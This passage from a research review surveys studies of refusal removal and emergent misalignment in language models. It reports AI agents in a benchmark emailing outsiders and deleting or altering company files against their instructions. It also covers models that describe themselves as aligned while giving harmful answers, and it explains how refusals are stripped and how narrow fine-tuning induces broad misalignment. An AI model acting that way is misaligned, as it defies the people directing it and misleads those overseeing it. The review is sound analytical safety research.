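The full causal test covers one model. A comparable test in Llama 3.1 gave almost the opposite result, with the moral subspace accounting for 85 per cent of the shift in refusal and 79 per cent of the shift in moral judgement. Llama's refusals apparently draw on broad moral content and seem to form earlier in processing than OLMo-3's do.

This would explain both of Llama's unusual results in the table. Its refusals were harder to remove, and removing them lowered its moral judgement score from 36 correct answers out of 48 to 29. Deleting random directions of the same size left the score almost unchanged, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction. A half-strength version of the edit lowered the score even though the model still refused 90 per cent of harmful requests. Even in Llama, the classifier could still separate moral from neutral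 text perfectly after the edit, so the model had kept the information but become worse at using it.

Qwen2.5 falls between the two, and for gpt-oss the evidence is only a correlation. Reblitz-Richardson stops short of concluding that refusals can be removed without damage when they respond to a narrow cue for harm, but not when they respond to more. The models differ in developer, training data, size and whether they reason before answering, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern. The gpt-oss model already fits such a rule badly, because its refusals seem to respond to harm alone but are the hardest to remove.

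The more basic point, that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model, has wider support. *HARC* (2026), a proposal for making safety training more robust, describes this separation in five model families. In Llama 3.1, the separation is widest in the later stages of processing. The proposed defence depends on tying the two more closely together, which would be pointless if they were already one mechanism. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* adds that a model can contain information about harm before it converts that information into a refusal.

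### More than one kind of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. A model may reply that it can't open an attachment, that a question is missing a crucial detail, or that it has no childhood memories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of requests that draw different kinds of refusal, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests, in three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

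Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely determined whether the chat models they studied refused. The newer results seem at first to contradict this. Each of the 11 sets gave a different direction, with similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and a few pairs nearly at right angles. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals caused by missing information or abilities.

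Yet when Joad and colleagues amplified any one of the directions, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, at broadly similar rates across directions. The style of refusal varied. One direction produced short expressions of confusion, another reminders that the model isn't human, and others moral disapproval or legal warnings.

To find out why, the researchers broke the internal activity down into many narrower features. A small core of features was active in every kind of refusal, along with many others specific to a particular subject or style. The 11 directions are different mixtures of these features, and all of them include some of the core. The 2024 result still holds as a finding about control, because strengthening or weakening one direction makes a model refuse more or less, but it does not show that refusal is one simple thing.

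Removing the component for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that called for other kinds of refusal. The collapse is a little less impressive because Joad and colleagues had picked harmful requests that the models already refused, so the refusal rate could only fall. The survival of the other refusals is stronger evidence. A copy that will write a phishing email may still point out, as its parent does, that the photograph it was asked to describe is not attached. "Uncensored" therefore describes a change in one family of refusals, and the copy can keep much of its parent's behaviour in the rest. All three models were small by current standards, and the different kinds of refusal might be more separate in larger ones.

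### Political refusals in DeepSeek-R1

Nearly every developer trains models to refuse help with explosives. Political refusals vary more between developers, so they help test whether the pattern extends beyond safety. The best-studied case is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collects 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly, leaving out any that one of three other models flagged as harmful.

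R1 declined to answer in only 2.7 per cent of its responses. In the other 97.3 per cent, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes out and produced a stock statement favourable to China. A test that checked only for apologies and refusals would have classed nearly all of these as compliance. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. This pattern could come from a tendency learned from examples, with more examples in some languages than in others, but not from a fixed list of banned topics.

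Models can easily lose or acquire this tendency to censor. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. They did well at mathematics and programming, but censored at most 0.3 per cent of the same questions. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell, but it also censored questions on political subjects that the 30 examples had not mentioned.

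The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer the questions it had been avoiding. The result, R1-1776, is an uncensored fine-tune with a political purpose. Perplexity's description of the model, *R1 1776*, reports that the company tested it on over 1,000 examples in several languages and that the model kept R1's reasoning ability. Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers from R1-1776 on the 10,030 questions.

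They then compared R1-1776's answers with those of the original R1, which they had induced to answer most of the same questions. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 preferred R1's answer in 58 per cent of cases and o3 in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, while R1 correctly placed the start of his activism. The preferences of two AI judges do not establish how accurate either set of answers was, but they suggest that the censored original already had the information and that training R1-1776 to answer without censorship did not improve its knowledge.

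*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses R1 as its main example and argues that the model's censorship is a substantial part of what it learned, which other people can partly edit. Post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer of censorship to remove. "Uncensoring" the model also doesn't uncover a neutral system, as people often assume, because pretraining has already absorbed the omissions and biases of its source material. The official R1 app does have separate filters on DeepSeek's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers, but the downloaded model censors without them. Lin also rejects the view that censorship is part of R1's essence, since outsiders have reduced it while keeping most of the model's ability.

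Lin's argument about shared parameters is right, but it doesn't establish how separable a behaviour is. Refusals in OLMo-3 share parameters with everything else, yet removing them changed almost nothing else. Removing them from Llama 3.1 also removed some moral judgement. Two behaviours can share parameters and still be nearly independent in practice, so researchers have to measure how independent they are in each model. R1's censorship seems to be a mixed case, in which a disposition interferes with an ability. Sensitive topics can switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning, even when they are only one part of a larger question.

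Lin's other point, that there is no neutral core to uncover, is harder to rebut. Perplexity describes R1-1776 as unbiased, but the model's answers about Tiananmen come from further training on material that Perplexity, an American company, chose. The retraining replaced one set of tendencies with another, so R1-1776 is a better example of a derivative with a new disposition than of a model that has only had its refusals removed.

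### Recognising harm without acting on it

The first premise of the argument was that one parent model yields derivatives that respond in opposite ways to harmful requests. This is literally true for some families and half true for Llama 3.1 in the most direct comparison available. For gpt-oss, a simple edit produced almost no difference. More extensive changes can presumably produce a larger one, given the compliance rates of published models. The premise holds if it means that a parent *can* have such derivatives, which is all the argument needs.

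How much the premise shows depends on why a stripped copy's answers differ from its parent's. The copy may no longer represent the request as harmful, which would be a deep difference, or it may still represent the harm but no longer act on it. The internal evidence favours the second explanation. Moral representations form before refusals do, and they survive the removal of refusals in all three model families that Reblitz-Richardson checked. In several other families, recognising harm is separate from refusing.

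Suppose a website uses two models to flag dangerous messages and adds a stripped copy of the first as a third reviewer. The copy only has to judge whether a message is dangerous, so if its representation of harm is intact, it should flag and miss mostly the same messages as its parent. The copy and its parent seemed like opposites when a fraudster asked for help, but as reviewers they would be close to duplicates. A stripped Llama might disagree with its parent more often, but partly because its judgement had become worse, and that kind of disagreement wouldn't help the website. Whether removing refusal also changes a model's decisions on matters unrelated to harm is a separate question.

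This prediction goes a little beyond the measurements. The classifier in Reblitz-Richardson's tests detected moral content in general, not danger specifically, and a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. The moral judgement test is better evidence because it records the model's own answers. However, the published results are overall scores, which do not show whether OLMo-3 judged the same scenarios correctly before and after the edit.

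## Unintended changes in judgement and initiative

Removing a model's refusals may also change how it weighs evidence or what it does on its own initiative. If so, the safety-stripped model makes decisions differently from its parent even on harmless tasks. Otherwise, a user who never asks for anything harmful should find the two interchangeable. Testing this requires a task that neither model would refuse.

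### Betting on Warsaw shares

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had four models bet on share prices. Two were official releases, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and two were abliterated copies made by the same modifier. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. For each company, it read a file containing briefings from AI analysts and a debate between optimists and pessimists, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence, chose a horizon of one, two or four weeks, and wrote a one-sentence "confession" stating a point against its own decision. The four models made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five attempts at each bet.

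Weekly share price movements are almost as unpredictable as a coin flip, so no model could consistently do better through skill. Any stable difference between the parent model and its copy therefore had to come from inclination. None of the models refused a bet.

The abliterated copies bet on a rise more often than their parents, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95 per cent confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The Warsaw market rose over the period, but parent and copy read identical files, so the rise can't explain the gap. The gap also appeared in the weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The copies showed no more skill than their parents. On the largest companies, the Gemma copy gained an average of 0.57 per cent in rising weeks and lost 0.61 per cent in falling ones, while its parent stayed near zero in both.

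On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Fafuła treats these opposite changes as the most surprising result, and their confidence intervals don't overlap, but the change in Gemma is too small for a user to notice. The share of Gemma's bets with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 per cent, which is a somewhat clearer sign of a fall, though Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data.

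In this Polish-language experiment, both copies used fewer words of doubt in their confessions. Per 100 words, expressions of risk and uncertainty fell from 3.68 to 2.73 in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Both copies also wrote longer confessions and used more concessions, such as "although" and "despite". If concessions count as doubt, Gemma's total rises slightly and only Qwen's falls. Neither copy became noticeably more or less decisive, since all four models made the same bet 91 to 95 per cent of the time when they saw the same file again. The Qwen copy chose a time horizon of one week in about 55 per cent of cases, compared with about 95 per cent for its parent, while both Gemma models nearly always chose one week.

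Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data. Only the prediction that abliterated copies would bet on a rise more often was fully confirmed. The prediction that they would less often report a confidence of 0.45 or lower failed, because hardly any answer from any of the four models was that low. Words of doubt became rarer, as predicted, but Fafuła had promised to finalise the list of words before the run and did so afterwards, and therefore reports the result as exploratory. The findings on confidence, length and time horizon are also exploratory.

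### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

An AI agent that can send emails and delete files has more ways to depart from its parent's behaviour than a model that only places bets. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) asked 12 models to summarise a company's confidential documents and write internal logs. The 128 scenarios covered 16 fields, such as aviation safety and finance. In half, the documents revealed serious wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicines, and in the other half, similar-looking documents showed nothing wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote all the documents. Besides writing logs, the models had tools to email anyone and to export, alter or delete files. According to their instructions, nobody would read anything except the logs.

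Four of the models tested were safety-stripped copies of four others. The table gives each parent's rate, followed by its copy's. The first two columns of figures cover only the scenarios with wrongdoing, and the last two cover all scenarios. An unauthorised action means emailing an outsider or exporting, altering or deleting files.

| Parent | Contacted outsiders | Any unauthorised action | Raised the matter internally | Completed the log |
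|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B | 43.4% → 6.9% | 57.8% → 30.9% | 51.7% → 23.4% | 98.9% → 93.0% |
| Mistral-24B | 27.5% → 0.3% | 84.1% → 65.3% | 35.3% → 10.3% | 89.4% → 95.5% |
| Llama-8B | 17.5% → 18.4% | 61.6% → 86.3% | 29.5% → 43.1% | 83.9% → 85.0% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 7.2% → 5.0% | 52.5% → 64.1% | 44.1% → 35.5% | 97.3% → 74.8% |

Each model went through the 64 wrongdoing scenarios five times, for 320 runs. The Mistral parent contacted outsiders in 88 runs and its abliterated copy in one. For Gemma, the count fell from 139 to 22. Llama's count rose by three and Qwen-Coder's fell by seven, changes that could easily be chance. Keluskar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that abliteration reduces whistleblowing, but their results show this clearly for only two of the four pairs.

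The other behaviours changed in different directions. Unauthorised actions became rarer in Gemma and Mistral and more common in Llama and Qwen-Coder. Half the scenarios were innocent, so the rates for those can be calculated by subtraction. In Qwen-Coder, unauthorised actions on innocent documents fell from about 42 to 17 per cent, so the overall increase came from documents that showed wrongdoing. The stripped Llama took more unauthorised actions on both kinds of document. Its rate on innocent ones rose to about 50 per cent from either 29 or 37 per cent, depending on which of the paper's two overall figures for the parent is used.

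It is debatable whether a model that reports less is a worse one. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, adopt a definition of whistleblowing in which someone with privileged access to an organisation's information voluntarily discloses its wrongdoing to an outside body that could put it right. Such a disclosure breaks a duty of secrecy for the public good. They argue that machines should be able to do this under rules, normally reporting to the organisation's own compliance staff first but going directly to an auditor or regulator in urgent cases. By that standard, the Gemma parent's readiness to email outsiders is not obviously a virtue. But the copy took less initiative through the proper channel too, raising matters internally less than half as often as its parent.

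Keluskar and colleagues describe all four copies as abliterated, but the Mistral and Llama copies belong to the Dolphin series, and their names don't indicate abliteration. They may be uncensored fine-tunes, in which case the text used to fine-tune them could have changed their behaviour. The largest proportional fall in whistleblowing and the only rise both come from these two copies. The two copies labelled as abliterated, Gemma and Qwen-Coder, came from different modifiers.

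### Released inhibition

One explanation for these changes is that the parent model already had the same tendencies and its refusal training suppressed them. Fine-tuning would then have removed that suppression without otherwise changing how the model makes decisions.

An experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this. The researchers inserted the internal activity associated with a concept, such as bread, into Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The released model reported 10.8 per cent of the insertions. With its refusals removed, it reported 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from zero to 7.3 per cent. The released model evidently had an ability to detect insertions that it rarely showed. The researchers hypothesise that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that removing refusals weakens the denial. Consistent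 with this, detection also rose when they further trained models to affirm that they have internal states.

Fafuła rejects released inhibition as an explanation for the share bets, partly because the parent models never refused a bet, so refusals couldn't have been suppressing their real opinions. But the lack of refusals doesn't rule out released inhibition, because training can hold an answer back without producing anything that looks like a refusal. The unaltered Gemma in the thought-injection experiment, for example, answered the question, usually with a "no".

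Fafuła also argues that releasing a model from restraint should make it more confident in every family, and Gemma did not become more confident. This is a better argument, although Gemma's change was tiny. The whistleblowing results are even harder to explain as a loss of restraint, which should lead to more action, because the stripped Gemma and Mistral contacted far fewer outsiders than the originals. It seems more likely that the concern for public safety that prompted those emails came partly from the same training as the refusals, and that removing the refusals weakened it.

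Inhibition may better explain the loss of doubtful language. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that refusing a harmful request and declining to answer for lack of knowledge partly share one internal representation. Weakening a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also made it decline less often when it did not know the answer. When asked who played a made-up character in a real film, the unaltered model could not recall the character, while the altered one named a fictitious actress. This fits the Qwen copy in the share experiment, which expressed less doubt and more confidence, but not the Gemma copy, which expressed slightly less confidence. The study tested only two small models.

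It is easy to mistake a general readiness to agree for a hidden opinion. In a pilot for *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), an abliterated copy of NVIDIA's Bolt model answered "yes" when asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Its parent had answered "no". Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, at first took this as a sign that refusal training had masked a view favourable to Beijing. The full study used pairs of opposing statements and scored each pair as

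score = P(yes to the statement matching Taipei's position) − P(yes to the statement matching Beijing's).

If a model says "yes" more often in general, both terms rise and the score hardly changes, as happened with Bolt. In Traditional Chinese, Bolt's average probability of agreeing rose from 0.62 to 0.71 for Taipei's statements and from 0.09 to 0.12 for Beijing's. On the pilot question, the parent's probability of agreeing was 0.42, close to undecided, and the edit raised it to 0.60.

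The copy in Ko's other pair, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also changed position. In Traditional Chinese, agreement with Beijing's statements fell from 0.59 to 0.33, while agreement with Taipei's barely rose, from 0.55 to 0.58. Release is plausible here because the parent had declined to answer 23 of 27 open questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and the copy declined none, whereas the Bolt parent had refused only one of 243 open questions on all subjects.

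A readiness to agree might even explain some of the optimism about Warsaw shares. Fafuła accepts that the copies may have become more positive in general and that only a test outside finance could show whether they have.

### Damage from the edit

Another possibility is that editing the parameters made the copies worse. Fafuła replies that a damaged model would produce noise and fail to follow instructions, whereas all four models always answered in the required format, and the Qwen copy followed the detailed instructions as well as its parent. The Gemma copy did slightly worse than its parent. In 85 per cent of cases it named a specific price or level that would change its answer, compared with 95 per cent for the parent.

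A damaged model can still fill in a form correctly, though, and damage can push a model consistently in one direction. The most direct check is to make a random edit of the same size and see whether it has the same effect. Fafuła did not include this control. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did, and random edits mostly produced no gain in detecting injected thoughts. In the earlier test of moral judgement in Llama 3.1, random edits also left the score almost unchanged. Side effects can therefore be specific to removing refusals, but nobody has shown this for the share bets.

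In the whistleblowing comparison, a general loss of competence probably explains part of the stripped Qwen-Coder's result. It completed its assigned log in only 74.8 per cent of runs, down from 97.3, so it may have left innocent files alone partly because it was doing less overall. The Mistral copy completed the log more often than its parent but almost stopped contacting outsiders, which doesn't look like a general loss of competence.

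### Faults in the packaging

A downloaded model usually includes, along with its parameters, a chat template, a short file that arranges the instructions and the user's message in the format used in its training. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that switching the template alone changes how a model describes itself. Anyone comparing a parent model with a community-made copy may therefore be comparing their templates as well as their parameters.

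This happened to Fafuła twice. In a pilot study, the parent and the copy had been compressed with different programs, and the copy appeared to have stopped expressing doubt and giving low-confidence answers. Fafuła called this an "excision of doubt". In the main study, which used uncompressed models, the Gemma copy gave answers of relatively low confidence more often than its parent, and the drop in doubtful words was the only pilot finding that held up. The second fault arose in the main study, because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions with stray brackets and symbols. Fafuła found the problem by checking the text each model had received, then discarded the copy's run and repeated it with the parent's template. All the published Gemma figures come from the repeat.

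Ko checked for such faults by comparing the parent's and copy's files piece by piece. In Bolt, 100 of 843 blocks of parameters differed, as did 144 of 1,223 in the Qwen model's edited file. The chat templates and other settings were identical. However, the Qwen copy stored 89 of its altered blocks at higher precision than its parent, so a small part of its change in position could come from compression.

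Keluskar and colleagues describe no comparable check. Their scoring detects properly formatted tool calls, so a faulty template that stopped a copy from using tools correctly would have made it look better behaved. But writing to the log also required a tool, and the Gemma and Mistral copies still wrote to it in more than 90 per cent of runs, so a fault of that kind can't explain why they stopped emailing outsiders. A subtler template fault that changed how the copies interpreted their role might still explain it.

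### What a handful of pairs can support

The share experiment's thousands of decisions make the estimates for its two pairs precise, but two pairs are a small sample. If abliteration raised or lowered each model's optimism at random, both copies would become more optimistic one time in four. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that abliteration generally makes models more optimistic. The whistleblowing comparison has four pairs, but they involve different modifiers and probably different methods, so it can't establish a general effect either.

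Fafuła's two pairs, run on identical inputs with the packaging faults removed, are enough to show that an abliterated copy can make different decisions from the original on a task that has nothing to do with refusing. This holds whether the cause is lost inhibition or collateral damage.

The evidence that the side effects depend on the parent model is also fairly good, though each study has a gap. The single modifier in the share experiment has not fully published the method and may have treated Gemma and Qwen differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applied one general approach to five parent models but adjusted its strength for each. At one injection strength, the average improvement in telling real injected thoughts from false alarms ranged from almost nothing in OLMo-3.1 to 32.9 percentage points in Gemma 3.

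In the whistleblowing comparison, abliteration made models from different developers less alike. Over all scenarios, the four parents took unauthorised actions in 43 to 50 per cent of runs, while the rates for their stripped copies ranged from 29 to 68 per cent. This matters for diversity because abliteration is popular, and if it gave every parent the same temperament, thousands of stripped models would converge on it. The variety comes from having different parents, however. A hundred people who strip the same parent in the same way will probably get much the same side effects, and so add only one new temperament between them. This does not apply to the deliberate or emergent changes of character that further training can produce.

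A model's willingness to bet can also change without its judgement becoming independent of its parent's. The Gemma copy and its parent must have bet differently at least 12.2 per cent of the time, since that is the net gap between them. But the copy may just need less encouragement to bet on a rise. In that case, it ranks the companies much as its parent does, and the same misleading briefing will mislead both. An investor who consulted both would get a second opinion on how bold to be, but not on which shares to buy. Fafuła did not report how closely the two models' rankings matched, but has published all 21,600 decisions, so others can check.

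## Fine-tuning that changes a model's values and character

An abliterated model that bets more readily on rising share prices has changed slightly and by accident, but further training can change a model much more. The most striking case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving harmfully on subjects the examples didn't cover. The fine-tuned model seems to have different values from the original, which would be a larger difference than answering more requests. How much variety it adds to a population of models depends on where the new values come from.

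### Insecure code and its side effects

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for programming help. Each reply contained code with a security flaw that the request hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model recommended crimes and praised dictators in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

How often it did so depended on the questions. In the original experiment, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned over 8 selected questions, and 6 per cent over 48 questions fixed in advance (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley and colleagues had picked the eight because the answers were interesting (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*), so the lower figure is a better guide to the model's general behaviour. Most later studies use the same kind of scoring,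 in which an AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold, which some studies set higher, keeps nonsense out of the count.

In one control, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes, training on secure code did not have the effect. In a second control, the flawed code was nearly identical, but the user had asked for it for a course on computer security. This training mostly did not have the effect either. The request made the author of the reply seem like a teacher supplying an example rather than someone slipping a flaw into a stranger's program.

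### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation starts in pretraining. A model that predicts text by all sorts of people has to represent many kinds of author and character, including swindlers and villains, because who is speaking affects what comes next. Post-training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice about car repair could teach it a special rule for cars, or it could strengthen a character who gives bad advice in general. Strengthening the character fits the examples and requires little new learning, but it also leads the model to give bad advice about money, politics and marriage.

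The effect of the innocent purpose also makes sense if each training example counts as evidence about the speaker. After *n* independent examples,

odds of a malicious speaker = starting odds × (P(example | malicious) / P(example | honest))ⁿ.

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at one to a million, and a malicious programmer is twice as likely as an honest one to supply flawed code without saying so. Twenty examples of such code bring the odds to about even, and thirty bring them to about a thousand to one. If the user asked for flawed code for a course, both programmers would be equally likely to supply it, so the examples wouldn't change the odds. Fine-tuning may push the parameters in a similar direction, though it doesn't perform this calculation.

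Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by training the model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into narrow features, to find which of 2.1 million had become more active after the training. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed them. Several other influential features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

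The researchers had built the autoencoder from the pretrained model's activity, which suggests that the feature existed before GPT-4o became an assistant. Reinforcement learning provided further evidence, because models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad answers in one field also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it can't teach a model a villain's opinions in any detail. Some of these models referred to playing a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

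### Blocking the character, and adding it

A feature that becomes active during bad training might be a result of the change rather than its cause. In July 2026, Nadaf tested this by identifying the relevant internal activity before any bad training.

The parent was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave it the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful, so any difference in internal activity had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace for each of four unrelated fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The model therefore represented recklessness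 in much the same way whether the subject was medicine or programming.

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the shared subspace throughout the same training, the figure was 0.0 per cent, while blocking a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding activity along the shared subspace to the untouched parent raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent as the strength of the addition increased, and at least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent. The parent could therefore give more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned copy without any change to its parameters.

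The experiment has three weaknesses. It used a single parent model. Nadaf took the subspace from the finished assistant, so it could have come from post-training rather than pretraining. Blocking the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The experiment therefore did not separate the trained behaviour from its wider effects, and the block may have prevented the model from representing any bad character or made all its answers better. Blocking the subspace after training removed only about a third of the misalignment.

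In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues investigated where emergent misalignment comes from. They trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The training made features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" role-play more active, and features linked to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity less active. Strengthening one feature in a Gemma model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after training on the harmful advice in any of the four models. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

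They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the influential features. The top documents included recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. This is consistent with the idea that models learn bad characters from fiction and other human writing, but doesn't prove it. The developers have not disclosed their pretraining data, so the documents came from a substitute collection. A document can also activate a feature without having contributed to its formation during training.

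Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on naturally incorrect human answers led to little misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. Villainous subject matter is evidently not enough to cause misalignment. The examples may have to show the assistant itself behaving badly, or it may matter that a model wrote them.

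### Lack of refusal and bad character

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model that answers every request is closer to being malicious. They compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a helpful-only version, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse.

Before any fine-tuning on incorrect advice, 7 per cent of the helpful-only model's answers were misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked how to handle an ordinary problem, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. The misaligned answers were confined to a few narrow areas and didn't extend across the test questions as emergent misalignment does. After the fine-tuning, the model became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained version, so refusal training had given no noticeable protection.

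In reinforcement learning, by contrast, helpful-only versions of the reasoning model o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained versions when both were rewarded for bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in this kind of training because the model learns from its own outputs. So refusal training may offer some protection, but only under some kinds of training.

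A model can also acquire a bad character and still refuse harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong change in its answers. The misalignment appeared mainly as harmful answers to innocent questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured refusals separately. Averaged over the 13 sets, each model's refusal rate changed by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points, even though several models had become much more harmful.

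Someone asking for help with a household budget would therefore be at greater risk from a misaligned model that refuses to write malware than from a typical abliterated model that agrees to write it. A model that refuses harmful requests can still give bad advice, and recognising harm doesn't always lead a model to refuse.

Uncensored fine-tunes are harder to classify. According to Wang and colleagues, the helpful-only model's 7 per cent misalignment probably came from OpenAI training it to answer requests for cruel insults and dangerous instructions. Further fine-tuning on harmless human writing raised its misalignment to as much as three times the original level, in the same narrow areas. An uncensored fine-tune trained on similar material could become misaligned in similar ways. There is less reason to expect this of an abliterated model, which has had no such training.

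### Evidence against a single bad character

If fine-tuning strengthened a single, coherent misaligned persona, the model should describe itself as misaligned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with six copies of a Qwen2.5 model, each trained on a different kind of bad example. The researchers showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

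The copies trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned one every time. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the insecure-code copy gave harmful answers to 65 per cent of the questions, the security-advice copy to 97 per cent and the legal-advice copy to 92 per cent. When the insecure-code copy was shown one of its own highly harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely one only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for its harmless answers.

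If a model's claim to be good can be dismissed as the lie of a deceitful character, nothing models say about themselves could count against the theory. A preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that these models represent harmful behaviour and self-description almost independently. Fine-tuning may then adjust several loosely connected traits that only sometimes form a consistent character.

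Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the persona account more directly. They measured how close each test question was to the bad training examples in the parent model's internal representation. In 12 combinations of model and training set, closer questions drew worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model that had adopted an evil persona should give harmful answers however little the question resembles its training. Models merely instructed to act evil showed no consistent link between distance and harmfulness.

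Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different copies of the same parent model. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Blocking the insecure-code direction in the medical copy raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Nadaf found that three separately trained copies had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. But all three had learned to give bad advice, in medicine, finance and sport, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for bad advice. Nadaf's finding therefore may not hold for copies trained on other kinds of data, such as insecure code.

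Other evidence suggests that bad training damages a model's general ability to play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this by having models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. After GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, its characters became cruder, and the share of their answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent. Each character also became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly. Across four model families, a measure of this consistency fell by 75 per cent on average.

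Much of this damage came from fine-tuning in general. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48 per cent and lowered consistency across the four families by 60 per cent. But bad training did more damage in every family. Costa and Vicente also found no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so the models had not become worse at everything. Fine-tuning could still have strengthened a bad character while making the others less distinct.

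### False beliefs and too much training

Fine-tuning may misalign a model even without harmful examples. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 model on wrong answers to harmless questions about subjects including mathematics and cooking. With mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 per cent of the time after training on mildly wrong answers, and over 60 per cent of the time after training on the most absurd ones. The model learned to write the wrong answers but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

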